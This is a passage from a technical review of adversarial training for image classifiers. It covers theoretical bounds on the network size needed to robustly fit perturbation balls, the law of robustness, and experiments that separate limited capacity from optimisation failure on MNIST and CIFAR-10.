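| Parameters that are always enough | 3.8 billion | 310 billion |

Under ℓ∞ the width bound is the same up to ρ = 1/2, but above 1/2 it jumps to min(N − 1, d), because every line through the origin passes within an ℓ∞ distance of 1/2 of some axis point. If a vector on the line is scaled so that its largest coordinate is 1/2, it differs from the corresponding axis point by exactly 1/2 in that coordinate and by at most 1/2 in the others. When ρ is above 1/2, the null space therefore cannot contain even one line, so the first layer needs at least d units. Two of the usual settings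 have ρ above 1/2. MNIST with a budget of 0.3 has ρ = 0.81 and a bound of 784 units, and SVHN has ρ = 0.67 and a bound of 3,072 units, or 9.4 million weights.

These bounds are for the hardest dataset with a given ρ. The axis points look nothing like photographs, and CIFAR-10 may need far fewer units. The weight counts assume a fully connected layer and include weights equal to zero. A convolutional layer, which applies the same small filters at every position, can copy all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to the next layer with nine weights. Most adversarial training experiments use convolutional networks, so the minimum of 0.85 million weights does not apply to them. Even among fully connected networks, this minimum rules out only small ones.

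### How many parameters are enough

Kim and colleagues proved upper bounds in three ranges of ρ, again for ℓ2.

When ρ is at most 1/(5N√d), about √N parameters are enough, so robustness requires no extra parameters. For CIFAR-10, this range ends at about ρ = 7 × 10⁻⁸, which is millions of times smaller than the budgets people train with.

Between that value and 1/(5√d), or 0.0036 for CIFAR-10, the bound is of order N · d^(1/4) · ρ^(1/2). This result allows the network to be wrong on an arbitrarily small share of each ball's volume, which is a serious weakness here because an attacker searches for those points.

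For larger ρ, the bound is of order Nd²ρ⁴, with no errors allowed. The construction first projects the data from d dimensions to m. A suitable projection shrinks the distances between points by a factor of about √(m/d) but leaves the radius of the balls unchanged. The projected balls stay apart as long as ρ is below about 0.4 · √(m/d), so m has to grow in proportion to ρ²d. The bound therefore amounts to about m² weights per training point.

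Kim and colleagues have nearly settled how wide the network must be when N exceeds d, since the required and sufficient widths both grow as ρ²d. The number of parameters it needs is much less certain. For CIFAR-10, the upper bound is about 4,500 times the lower bound at ρ = 0.3 and about 40,000 times at ρ = 0.9. Kim and colleagues closed this gap, up to logarithmic factors, for datasets in which d is comparable to N or larger, but CIFAR-10 has 16 times as many images as dimensions.

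Some of the gap comes from how one counts parameters. Li and colleagues counted only non-zero weights and proved that about Nd of them are enough when ρ is below 1/2, under either ℓ2 or ℓ∞. CIFAR-10 meets this condition at the usual ℓ∞ budget. Its Nd is 154 million, the number of pixel values in the training set, before logarithms and constants. Their theorem covers two classes, but ten such networks, each separating one class from the rest, would handle all ten. A large but feasible network is therefore enough to fit CIFAR-10 robustly.

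The memorising network of Vardi and colleagues is 12 units wide, however many points it memorises. Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, proved that no network of fixed width can keep a fixed level of robustness as the dataset grows, and that a width of order log N is enough when ρ is small. Under ℓ2, a network of width k cannot robustly memorise every dataset if the radius exceeds 2,416 · N^(−2/k) times the distance between classes. At width 12 and N = 50,000, this excludes only radii above about 400 times that distance, although balls around points of different classes already overlap when the radius exceeds half of it. At this width, the theorem excludes no smaller radii than the overlap does until the dataset has about 10²² points.

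### Smooth fitting and the law of robustness

Robust memorisation puts no limit on how steeply the network's output changes in the gaps between balls. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied a stricter requirement, that the output change slowly everywhere. They measured this by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest change in output per unit of ℓ2 distance between inputs. Their law of robustness states that a model with p parameters that fits N noisy labels more closely than the noise level must have

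L ≥ √(Nd/p)

up to constants and logarithms. With as many parameters as data points, L is at least about √d, or 55 for CIFAR-10's dimensions. Keeping L at a constant level takes about Nd parameters, d times as many as an ordinary fit needs by the usual count of one parameter per equation.

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose the labels are random, +1 or −1, and fix one function with Lipschitz constant L. In high dimensions, a smooth function stays close to its average over most of the data, so it can't be near +1 often and also near −1 often. The rarer of the two has a probability of at most about e^(−d/L²). The function must take both values many times to fit the data well, so the chance that it fits all N points is at most about e^(−Nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent about e^p meaningfully different functions. The chance that any of them fits is at most e^(p − Nd/L²),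 which is negligible unless L² is at least about Nd/p.

Bubeck and Sellke showed that the law is close to the best possible. A model can fit the data by placing a smooth bump of the right sign on every training point, which takes N(d + 1) numbers and keeps L constant.

The law assumes that the weights are not astronomically large, that the inputs come from a distribution on which smooth functions stay near their average, and that the labels contain noise. The noise assumption is the most doubtful for image benchmarks. Without label noise, a small, smooth model might fit the data perfectly, and the law would not apply. Bubeck and Sellke suggested treating the ordinary test error of a good model as the noise. They thought that a version without noise would have to take the training algorithm into account.

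They also applied the law to real data, which they called highly speculative. For MNIST they guessed an effective dimension between 15 and 150, for which the law predicts 1 to 10 million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust test accuracy jumped to about 90% at 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. For ImageNet the law predicts 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. The MNIST comparison supports the law only weakly, because the guessed dimension alone spans a factor of ten.

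L is also an awkward measure for a classifier, because rescaling the scores changes L without changing any decision. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) replaced L with the average ℓ2 distance from an input to the decision boundary. They proved that, in high dimensions, a classifier that fits the training data with about N parameters has a small average distance, and that a large average distance again requires about Nd parameters. They assumed that every classifier in the family makes some errors on new data, which serves the same purpose in the proof as label noise. Because the measure is an average, a classifier can score well on it and still be easy to attack on some images.

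The assumption about weight size is necessary for deeper networks, since Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with enormous weights that violate the law. Shmalo (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, proved that, up to one logarithmic factor, the law holds for two-layer ReLU networks with weights of any size. Each hidden unit puts a kink in the function along a flat surface, and kinks on different surfaces cannot cancel, so a smooth function can have only small kinks. Fitting noisy labels smoothly therefore requires roughly one hidden unit per data point. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, that means about 50,000 units with 3,072 weights each, or roughly Nd weights in total.

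### Robust training error and robust test error

Li and colleagues pointed out that the law of robustness concerns training error and smoothness, not accuracy on new data under attack. They proved that low robust test error can require a far larger network than low robust training error, even when a flat surface separates the classes.

Their construction uses a grid with K positions along each of d − 1 axes. Each grid position has one data point, at a height very slightly above or below ½. The points above ½ form one class and the points below form the other, so a flat surface at height ½ separates them. An efficient algorithm can learn a good flat boundary from a number of examples proportional to d. Points at different grid positions are at least 1/K apart, so the classes are also well separated.

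An attacker can push every point onto the surface at height ½, because the attack radius is larger than the small offset. A robust classifier must therefore correctly label the middle point at every grid position. The pattern of points above and below is arbitrary, so networks of a size that works for every pattern must be able to produce almost any labelling of K^(d−1) points. With K = 5 and d = 11, that is 9.8 million points. The resulting lower bound on network size grows as K^((d−1)/6), and for some pattern, every smaller network has a robust test error above a fixed constant. At K = 5 and d = 3,072, the bound is about 10³⁵⁷ parameters. By contrast, robustly fitting N training examples from the same grid takes only about Nd weights.

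This number is not an estimate for CIFAR-10, because nothing suggests that natural images follow an arbitrary pattern over exponentially many cells. Li and colleagues therefore also considered data on a manifold, a curved surface with a small intrinsic dimension k inside the d-dimensional space. The size needed for low robust test error is then exponential in k instead of d, apart from a logarithmic factor in the exponent. For MNIST, they cited an estimate of k near 10. But the upper bound covers only attacks that stay on the manifold, and an ordinary pixel attack can leave it.

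Li and colleagues conjectured that robust accuracy drops from training to test because practical networks have limited expressive power. If they are right, a network can have ample capacity to reach zero robust training error but too little to be robust on new images. Their proofs give no reason to blame limited capacity when a large network's robust training loss stays high.

Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, proved a related theorem about two-layer networks that minimise the ordinary training loss on clean examples. When robust memorisation is much harder than ordinary memorisation, these networks' robust accuracy on new data has an upper limit, which may be low.

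### Whether training finds such networks

The memorisation theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them. *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks* (Yu, Gao and Zhang) proves that computing robustly memorising networks with certain simple structures is NP-hard, so no efficient method works in every case unless P = NP. Training might still succeed on typical data. Whether gradient descent can find memorising networks close to the smallest possible size is an open question even without an attacker, according to *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026).

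Gao and colleagues proved that adversarial training works for extremely wide networks. Their theorem concerns a network with H hidden layers of m units each. Gradient descent keeps the weights close to their random starting values, within a distance controlled by a number R. If m is at least of order R⁹H¹⁶/τ⁷ and at least of order d², then with high probability training reaches a loss within τ of the lowest worst-case loss available within that distance.

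The proof works because the output of a very wide network is almost a linear function of its weights near their initial values. With a convex loss, gradient descent then behaves almost as it would on a convex problem, which has no bad local minima. The attack changes the inputs at every step, but the proof allows the loss function to change each time, so it holds for any attack, including a weak one.

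That leaves open whether the lowest available loss is small. Gao and colleagues proved that it is small for sufficiently wide two-layer networks with smooth units, assuming that the network's infinite-width limit can represent a robust classifier. Together, the two results imply that adversarial training can bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero if the perturbation balls of different classes do not overlap.

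The required width is far from practical. Halving τ multiplies the first of the two width requirements by 128, and doubling the number of layers multiplies it by about 65,000. For CIFAR-10, d² alone is 9.4 million units per layer, or about 9 × 10¹³ weights between two layers, before constant factors. The width that guarantees a low achievable loss is generally exponential in d. The theorem also covers only the attack used in training, so a network trained against a weak attack could satisfy it and have no robustness to PGD. Gao and colleagues believed that real networks can fit robustly much closer to their starting weights than the theory requires, which would reduce the necessary width, but they did not prove it.

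## Experiments that vary network size and perturbation size

The proofs leave open whether ordinary adversarial training finds a network that fits every perturbation ball, and how large the network must be for it to do so. The obvious test is to train networks of different sizes against the same attack, or to train the same network against attacks with different perturbation sizes.

### Small networks that ignore the image

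Mądry and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2017. They started with a tiny convolutional network for MNIST, with 2 filters in the first layer, 4 in the second and a fully connected layer of 64 units. They then doubled all three widths four times, ending with 32 filters, 64 filters and 1,024 units. Most of the weights feed the fully connected layer, so each doubling roughly quadrupled the total, which grew from about 13,000 to 3.2 million. The perturbation budget was 0.3.

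With ordinary training, even small networks could classify the digits accurately. When trained against PGD, the smallest ones assigned every image to the same class. Bubeck and Sellke noted a jump in robust test accuracy at around 200,000 parameters, which matches the third of the five network sizes. The robust training loss fell as the networks grew. The paper's main MNIST network, which has the same layer widths as the largest one in the sweep, reached 100% robust training accuracy.

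The loss function explains why a small network might end up ignoring its input. A network that gives all ten classes a probability of 0.1 has a loss of ln 10, about 2.30, on every image. No attack can raise this loss, because the output never changes. A network that puts 0.95 on the right label of a clean digit, but only 0.02 after an attack, has a loss of 3.91 on the attacked digit, so adversarial training rates it worse than the constant network. The slope of zero in the one-dimensional example was the same kind of solution, but the balls overlapped in that example. The MNIST balls don't overlap, and larger networks fit them, so the collapse comes from the small networks or from how they train.

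Whether small networks collapse also depends on the objective. *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Kim and Wang, 2022) modifies PGD so that it stops just before the probability of the right label drops below a threshold c, which the paper recommends setting between 0.5 and 1. If the probability is already below c on the clean image, the image is left unchanged. With c = 0.5, a network that gives the right label a probability above 0.5 on every clean image has a loss of at most 0.69, however fragile it is. The constant network still has a loss of 2.30, so it is no longer an attractive solution. Kim and Wang reported that their method did not collapse even with small networks. But the method doesn't require a network to fit the whole of every ball, so this result isn't evidence that small networks could do so.

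### A ResNet and a version ten times wider

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared two ResNets, convolutional networks in which shortcut connections carry signals past some of the layers. One was ten times as wide as the other. A convolutional layer's weight count grows with the product of its input and output widths, so the wide network had about 100 times as many weights, roughly 46 million compared with 0.46 million. They trained each network in three ways, with ordinary training, FGSM training and PGD training, using a budget of 8/255 for the two adversarial methods. The losses below are averages over the kind of image used in training, and the accuracies are for test images.

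| Training | Final loss, narrow | Final loss, wide | Clean accuracy, narrow (%) | Clean accuracy, wide (%) | PGD accuracy, narrow (%) | PGD accuracy, wide (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0036 | 0.0037 | 92.7 | 95.2 | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| FGSM | 0.0115 | 0.0056 | 87.4 | 90.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD | 1.11 | 0.022 | 79.4 | 87.3 | 43.7 | 45.8 |

Width made no difference to the loss in ordinary training, where the narrow network already fitted the images almost perfectly. In PGD training, the wide network's loss was about 50 times lower than the narrow network's (0.022 versus 1.11). The wide network's loss corresponds to a typical probability of 0.98 on the right label of an attacked image, compared with 0.33 for the narrow network.

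This is strong evidence against the claim that networks in general lack the capacity for robust fitting. A loss of 0.022 means at most about 3% of the attacked training images are misclassified, and Mądry and colleagues reported 100% robust training accuracy for the wide network. That network has fewer than a third of the 154 million weights in Li and colleagues' estimate, which leaves out constants and logarithms.

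The same comparison does suggest that robust fitting takes a larger network than ordinary fitting, as Mądry and colleagues concluded. But it includes only two sizes, and wider networks may also be easier to optimise. The narrow network might have been able to represent a much better solution than training found. Experiments with random labels help to separate limited capacity from difficult optimisation.

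Widening the network raised robust accuracy on test images by only about two points, although clean accuracy rose by eight.

### Larger budgets and 100 passes through the data

The results in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* look less favourable. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained networks of several sizes on CIFAR-10, including ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, using ten-step PGD at 8/255. They trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training set) and cut the learning rate after epochs 30 and 60. Both ResNets easily fit clean images in ordinary training. Under attack, hardly any network reached zero training error, and a large increase in parameters reduced the error by only a small factor.

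They also trained ResNet-18 at perturbation budgets from 1/255 to 16/255. Robust training error rose substantially with the budget. At 16/255, even the error on clean training images hardly reached zero.

Overlapping balls cannot explain this, since ρ is still only 0.59 for CIFAR-10 at 16/255. In the one-dimensional example, raising ρ from 0.30 to 0.59 made the required slope only 1.7 times as steep. The clean errors are probably a milder form of what happened to the small MNIST networks. ResNet-18 can classify all the clean images correctly, but when it can't also protect all of them from a large attack, misclassifying some may reduce the worst-case loss on others.

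On SVHN, training always failed at budgets above 16/255. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attributed this to attacked images crossing into other classes and mixing with the images there. The perturbation balls around the closest pair of differently labelled SVHN images overlap from about 12/255, so no network can classify every point in every ball correctly at these budgets. But a few overlapping pairs would add little to the average loss, so they are unlikely to fully explain the failure.

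Zhang, Zhu and colleagues took their curves as evidence that capacity is often insufficient. But they also wrote that near-zero robust training error requires a large number of parameters or enough epochs. They fixed the number of epochs at 100, so their experiments can't rule out that the same networks would have reached near-zero error with more training.

### Perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy

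Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a wide ResNet that fully fitted the CIFAR-10 training set under attack. Its test accuracy was about 87% on clean images but only 47% under attack. On MNIST, test accuracy under attack was around 90%, close to the corresponding training accuracy.

This probably does not independently confirm the result of Mądry and colleagues, because the two papers share three authors and their wide networks have almost the same test accuracies. Dong and colleagues trained a network to almost 100% robust training accuracy, which is better evidence that the result is repeatable.

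Schmidt and colleagues suspected that the gap between training and test accuracy came from a lack of data, and proved that this can happen in a simple model. Two classes have centres at θ and −θ, where θ has d coordinates of size about 1. Each example is its class centre plus random noise of size σ in every coordinate. Averaging all n examples, after flipping the signs of those from the class centred at −θ, gives an estimate w of θ with an error of about σ/√n in each coordinate. The classifier predicts the class from the sign of w·x.

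For a typical clean example from the first class, the score w·x is about d, because each coordinate contributes about 1. An ℓ∞ attacker can lower it by ε times the sum of the absolute values of w's coordinates. With few examples, the estimation errors dominate this sum, which is then about dσ/√n. The attacker can therefore lower the score by about εdσ/√n, and the score stays positive only if

n > ε²σ², approximately.

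When σ is of order d^(1/4), a single example is enough for 99% accuracy on clean data, but robust classification takes about ε²√d examples. For CIFAR-10's dimensions, √d is 55. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that every learning algorithm needs this many examples, up to a logarithmic factor. The bound applies to networks of any size, so a larger network would not help.

Natural images are very different from samples of two Gaussian distributions, so the theorem only shows that a shortage of data could produce such a gap. However, their experiments on real images support the same explanation. They trained on subsets of SVHN and took the best result over several network sizes for each subset. As the subsets grew, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

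*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* separates the effects of width on training and test accuracy more clearly. Ding, Lui and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on versions of MNIST at widths from one eighth to four times its normal width. Under ordinary training, clean training and test accuracy were the same at every width. Under PGD training, robust training accuracy rose with width until it was close to 100%, but robust test accuracy stopped rising at the normal width, so widening the network further only increased the gap between them.

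One experiment used wide ResNets with width factors of 0.25, 1 and 4, trained on versions of CIFAR-10. Robust training accuracy was still rising at the largest width, while robust test accuracy levelled off after a factor of 1. These results suggest that wider networks are better at fitting their training set under attack, but they give much less reason to expect that a better fit will make a network more robust on new images.

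Ding and colleagues also varied the number of training images, from 1,000 to the full set. With more images, robust training accuracy fell and robust test accuracy rose, and on CIFAR-10 neither trend had levelled off at the full set. Training accuracy would fall if a fixed network ran short of capacity, but it would also fall if the number of training steps were fixed, because each image would get fewer passes as images were added.

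### Why some networks fit and others do not

Differences in both network width and training time probably explain the disagreement between Mądry and colleagues and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, which puts it between the narrow and wide networks of Mądry and colleagues in size. If robust fitting becomes possible only near the upper end of that range, an incomplete fit with ResNet-18 is unsurprising. ResNet-50 has roughly twice as many parameters, but it differs mainly in depth, which may help less than width.

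Training time also differs. The curves of Schmidt and colleagues run to about 80,000 steps. If each step used 128 images, a common choice, that is about 205 epochs, twice as many as in the runs of Zhang, Zhu and colleagues. In the CIFAR-10 curves of Mądry and colleagues, the robust training loss dropped sharply whenever they cut the learning rate, so an incomplete fit may also depend on when those cuts come. We cannot tell from the published results alone how much of the difference is due to width and how much to training time.

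Two other differences matter less. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained against ten steps of PGD and Mądry and colleagues against seven, but Dong and colleagues reached almost 100% against ten. Data augmentation doesn't explain the wide network's low loss either, because the random crops and mirror images that Mądry and colleagues used make the task harder by giving the network many versions of each image to fit.

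The dataset matters a great deal, in a way that ρ does not capture. MNIST at a budget of 0.3 is easier to fit than CIFAR-10 at 8/255, although judging by ρ it should be harder. Most MNIST pixels are almost black or almost white, so if a network rounds each pixel to 0 or 1, a change of 0.3 to such a pixel has no effect. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their robust MNIST network had learned thresholds of this kind. A network can do this with very few filters, but the same method does not work on CIFAR-10, where many pixels have intermediate values.

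Ding and colleagues tested the role of pixel values directly by pushing those of CIFAR-10 images towards 0 and 1, which left the objects recognisable. They trained and tested the same architecture on each version, with the same budget. When the values were pushed moderately far, robust test accuracy was 79.7%, compared with 43.2% on the original images. Clean accuracy after adversarial training fell from 85.4% to 80.0%. Changing the pixel values raised robust test accuracy by 36 points, compared with two points for the tenfold increase in width.

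Two 2026 studies used larger models, but neither isolates the effect of size. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares four ImageNet classifiers, including two vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. All four were trained against three-step PGD at 4/255. The ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule, weaker augmentation and a different optimiser from the other three, which were trained for 300 epochs. Any difference in robustness between the ResNet and the others could therefore come from the training instead of the size or design of the network.

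*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports experiments with a single vision transformer on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The setup treats all layers before the last as a fixed feature extractor. Robust test error fell as the number of training images or the signal-to-noise ratio increased. This fits the argument of Schmidt and colleagues about data but doesn't answer the question about capacity. Studies of scaling laws, which vary model size, data and compute together, provide better evidence on large models.

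### Near-zero loss against a weak attack

In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Mądry and colleagues, the wide network trained against FGSM had the lowest loss on attacked images, about a quarter of the wide network's loss in PGD training, but it had no robustness to PGD.

This network classified 95.1% of test images correctly under FGSM but only 90.3% of clean ones, so the attack was making images easier to classify. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, and the resulting pattern can reveal that label. The network can then learn to recognise the pattern instead of becoming robust, a problem known as label leaking. When ε is smaller, the loss is often close to linear across the ball, and FGSM then finds nearly the same perturbations as PGD, so a low FGSM loss is more informative.

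In catastrophic overfitting, FGSM training works for a while before it fails. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255. In one run, accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, while the network still resisted FGSM. In three other runs, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21.

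To see what happened inside that epoch, Pan repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, fell from 0.82 to 0.00. FGSM was no longer finding harmful perturbations, so the network was in effect training on clean images. The network's size had not changed, so a lack of capacity is an unlikely cause of the drop in PGD accuracy.

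The training loss barely reflected the collapse. Pan kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout, and measured loss and accuracy along a straight line from these averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Along this line, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, but the network lost 69–77% of its accuracy under PGD. Because the loss changed so little, it gave gradient descent almost no push back toward the robust weights. The loss could not have approached zero in these runs, because a label smoothing of 0.4 keeps it above about 1.44.

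A slightly stronger attack might not have revealed the problem. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% while accuracy under ten-step PGD collapsed. Checking a low training loss therefore requires an attack considerably stronger than the one used in training, even on the training images.

Pan proposed resetting the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best value. Combined with a modified single-step training loss, this prevented collapse in all four CIFAR-10 runs and gave an average AutoAttack accuracy of 50.45%. Without the resets, two of the four runs collapsed. Pan calculated that four runs without a collapse are still consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The resets also don't work for plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights eventually drift away from the robust solution too.

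## Experiments with random labels: too little capacity or failed optimisation?

When adversarial training stops with the loss well above zero, the network may be unable to represent a better solution, or gradient descent may have failed to find one that exists. Experiments with random labels help to distinguish these causes. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues used them to show that ordinary networks have spare capacity, and the same reasoning applies to adversarial training.

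A network can fit random labels robustly only by memorising every perturbation ball. This is possible in principle, since ρ is only about 0.50 for CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels, but it should be harder than fitting the true labels because similar images often have different labels and the decision boundary has to pass between them. A network that fits the random labels robustly therefore almost certainly has enough capacity to fit the true ones. If it fails, the cause could be either too little capacity or failed optimisation.

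### One architecture, two training methods

Dong and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10 with WRN-28-10, a 28-layer ResNet ten times the usual width, with about 36 million parameters. They used ten-step PGD with perturbations of up to 8/255, and compared plain PGD training with TRADES at β = 6. They used no data augmentation, weight decay or dropout with either method.

With the true labels, PGD training and TRADES both reached almost 100% training accuracy on clean and attacked images. With random labels, TRADES still fitted 99.80% of the clean training images and 99.55% of the attacked ones, but PGD training failed to converge. The TRADES network trained on random labels had an accuracy of 9.8% on clean test images, about the same as guessing, and 0.15% under attack.

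The same contrast appeared on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and SVHN, with two other architectures, and under ℓ2 attacks, although TRADES did not reach 100% on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, TRADES even fit random labels at 16/255, where ρ is about 1.

The TRADES result means that WRN-28-10 has enough capacity to fit randomly labelled balls, so a lack of capacity cannot explain why PGD training failed with the same architecture. It also failed with WRN-34-20, which has about five times as many parameters, and with the still larger WRN-70-16. Dong and colleagues tried single-step attacks, three optimisers, two learning rates and two learning-rate schedules, without success. PGD training converged at a budget of 1/255, but not at 2/255 or above. At 2/255, ρ is only about 0.13, so the gap between differently labelled images was not the obstacle.

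Dong and colleagues measured robust accuracy in these runs with ten-step PGD only, so gradient masking could have inflated the TRADES result. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) repeated training runs on CIFAR-100, changing only the random seed. At β = 3, one run had a test accuracy of 24.4% under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack, while another had 28.7% and 10.4%. Masking of this kind occurred in every run at β = 1 but was rare at β = 6, the value in the random-label experiment, where it affected one run in ten with batches of 128 images and none with larger batches. Masking is therefore an unlikely explanation for the TRADES fit. But Li, Liang and colleagues trained on true labels, and running AutoAttack on the randomly labelled training images would be a better check.

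### Why PGD training fails

Dong and colleagues blamed unstable gradients. A small change in the weights can move the worst attack on an image to a quite different point in the ball, and the gradient that updates the weights can then change abruptly.

Their theorem puts a limit on this change. Let g(θ) be the gradient of the clean loss with respect to the weights θ, and G(θ) the gradient of the worst-case loss. Assume that moving an image by a distance r changes the weight gradient by at most Kr. Then, for any two settings of the weights,

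‖G(θ₁) − G(θ₂)‖ ≤ ‖g(θ₁) − g(θ₂)‖ + 2εK

The proof uses the fact that the attacked image at θ₁ is at most ε from the clean one, so G(θ₁) is within εK of g(θ₁). The same holds at θ₂, and adding the two errors gives 2εK. When θ₁ and θ₂ are very close, the first term on the right is close to zero, but the 2εK term is unchanged.

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, proved a similar bound and illustrated it with a model that has a single weight θ and one input, x = 1. The loss is ln(1 + e^(θx)), so training should make θ negative. The attacker raises the loss most by lowering x to 1 − ε when θ is negative and raising x to 1 + ε when θ is positive. Near θ = 0, the slope of the loss with respect to θ is half the attacked value of x, so it jumps from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2 as θ rises through zero. The jump of ε equals 2εK because K is ½ at that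 point.

With ε = 0.6, the slopes are 0.2 and 0.8, so gradient descent takes uneven steps, but all in the right direction. With ε = 1.2, the slopes are −0.1 and 1.1, so gradient descent pushes θ back to zero from both sides, and the model's output no longer depends on its input.

The bound alone does not explain the random-label results. It is only an upper limit on how much the gradient can change, and it is the same for true labels, on which PGD training converges. Dong and colleagues derived a similar bound for TRADES but could not compare its constant with K. The case for unstable gradients therefore depends mainly on their measurements.

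They moved a network's initial weights a short way in a random direction and recomputed the attacks. The gradient of the PGD loss changed abruptly even for tiny moves, while the gradients of the TRADES loss and the clean loss changed smoothly. During PGD training, the gradients for the same images were also less similar from one epoch to the next. This second measurement is weaker evidence, since inconsistent gradients could be a result of failed training rather than its cause.

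TRADES seems to avoid the problem because, unlike PGD training, it fits the clean images first. An untrained network gives almost the same output everywhere in the ball around an image, so the term that penalises changes in the output starts out small and the clean loss dominates. In the random-label run, accuracy on clean training images began to rise during the first 25 epochs, while robust accuracy did not. The gradient of the penalty grew later, and the network then fitted the attacked images too.

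PGD training also failed when only 80% of the labels were random. Dong and colleagues compared the gradients from 100 correctly labelled images with those from 100 mislabelled ones. In ordinary training, the correctly labelled ones had larger gradients at first, which helped the network start learning. In PGD training, the two groups' gradients were almost the same size. Dong and colleagues argued that the unstable gradients from the mislabelled images overwhelmed the useful ones.

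### Changing the route but not the destination

To test their explanation, Dong and colleagues trained on a mixture of the two losses:

(1 − γ) × clean loss + γ × adversarial loss

Raising γ gradually from 0 to 1 during training made it converge on random labels. At γ = 1 the mixture is exactly the loss on which PGD training had failed, so a solution existed that PGD training had not found. This is the most direct evidence that the failure came from optimisation.

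Raising ε gradually has a similar effect, and Liu and colleagues tried it on small networks, where a shortage of capacity seems most plausible. Their MNIST networks had the same layer widths as those in the size experiment by Mądry and colleagues. With ε fixed at 0.4, two of the smaller networks failed to converge, one with roughly 50,000 parameters and the other with roughly 200,000. When ε rose gradually, both trained successfully and had competitive robust test accuracy.

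Mądry and colleagues used a smaller budget, so the results are not directly comparable, but some failures in their experiment that looked like a lack of capacity may also have been failures to train. Liu and colleagues also pointed out that pruning a large robust network can produce a small robust one. The small network can therefore represent a robust solution, even if training it from scratch doesn't find one.

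They also proposed a mechanism for the collapse of small networks. A ReLU unit is "dead" if it outputs zero for every input. An attacker cannot change a dead unit's output, so adversarial training tends to favour dead units. If every unit in a layer dies, the network's output no longer depends on the image, and no gradient reaches the earlier layers to revive them. This is more likely when the layer is narrow, because fewer units have to die, and when ε is large.

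### What a larger budget does to the loss landscape

Liu and colleagues also tracked the training of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several budgets. During the first 2,000 steps, larger budgets gave smaller gradients, the weights moved away from their starting point more slowly, and robust training error took longer to fall. During the last 2,000 steps, gradients almost vanished in ordinary training but stayed large in adversarial training, and they were larger at larger budgets. The minima were also sharper, meaning that the loss rose more steeply around them.

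The slow start is good evidence of an optimisation problem, but the large gradients at the end are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues measured the gradient on individual batches. If a network cannot fit all the images, the gradients from different batches point in different directions, even at the best solution available. Too little capacity could therefore also produce large final gradients.

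The instability also depends on the direction the weights move. When Liu and colleagues shifted the weights slightly at the end of training, the attacks hardly changed if the direction was random, but changed a great deal if it was the direction of greatest curvature. Dong and colleagues saw abrupt changes even when the weights moved in a random direction, but they started from untrained weights.

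### Gradual schedules in practice

On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues raised the perturbation budget linearly from zero to the full 8/255 over the first 100 of 200 epochs. ResNet-18's robust test error under a 100-step adaptive PGD attack was 55.7%, compared with 57.3% when the budget was constant. For VGG, an older convolutional network, robust error fell by only 0.4 points, but clean error fell from 28.3% to 23.6%. Some of these gains may come from training for less time at full strength, which gives the model less time to overfit. Raising the learning rate gradually did not have the same benefit on MNIST, where some runs still failed to converge.

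The gains can be much larger when training starts from a network that has already learned from clean images. In *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025) adapted such networks to new datasets over 50 epochs. Their schedule kept ε at zero for the first 12 epochs, raised it steadily until epoch 37 and then held it constant. One test used Swin, a vision transformer, on a dataset of 100 aircraft variants with a budget of 4/255. The schedule gave 73.8% clean test accuracy and 32.0% robust test accuracy, compared with 7.7% and 4.8% for a constant budget.

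The pretrained network was the same in both cases, so its capacity cannot explain the difference. With the constant budget, validation accuracy on clean images did not pass 5% until after epoch 30, which left little time to learn the task.

The budget also has to rise slowly. When Ngnawé and colleagues switched directly from zero to full strength, accuracy dropped back to its starting level and didn't recover, unless the clean phase had been short. A schedule doesn't always help. When they started from an already robust version of Swin, it reduced robust accuracy on the aircraft from 56.5% to 49.9%. In the work they cited on adversarial training from scratch, a gradual start had helped vision transformers but made little difference to ResNets. A gradual schedule probably helps most when training at full strength would get stuck early.

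### What a better optimiser changes

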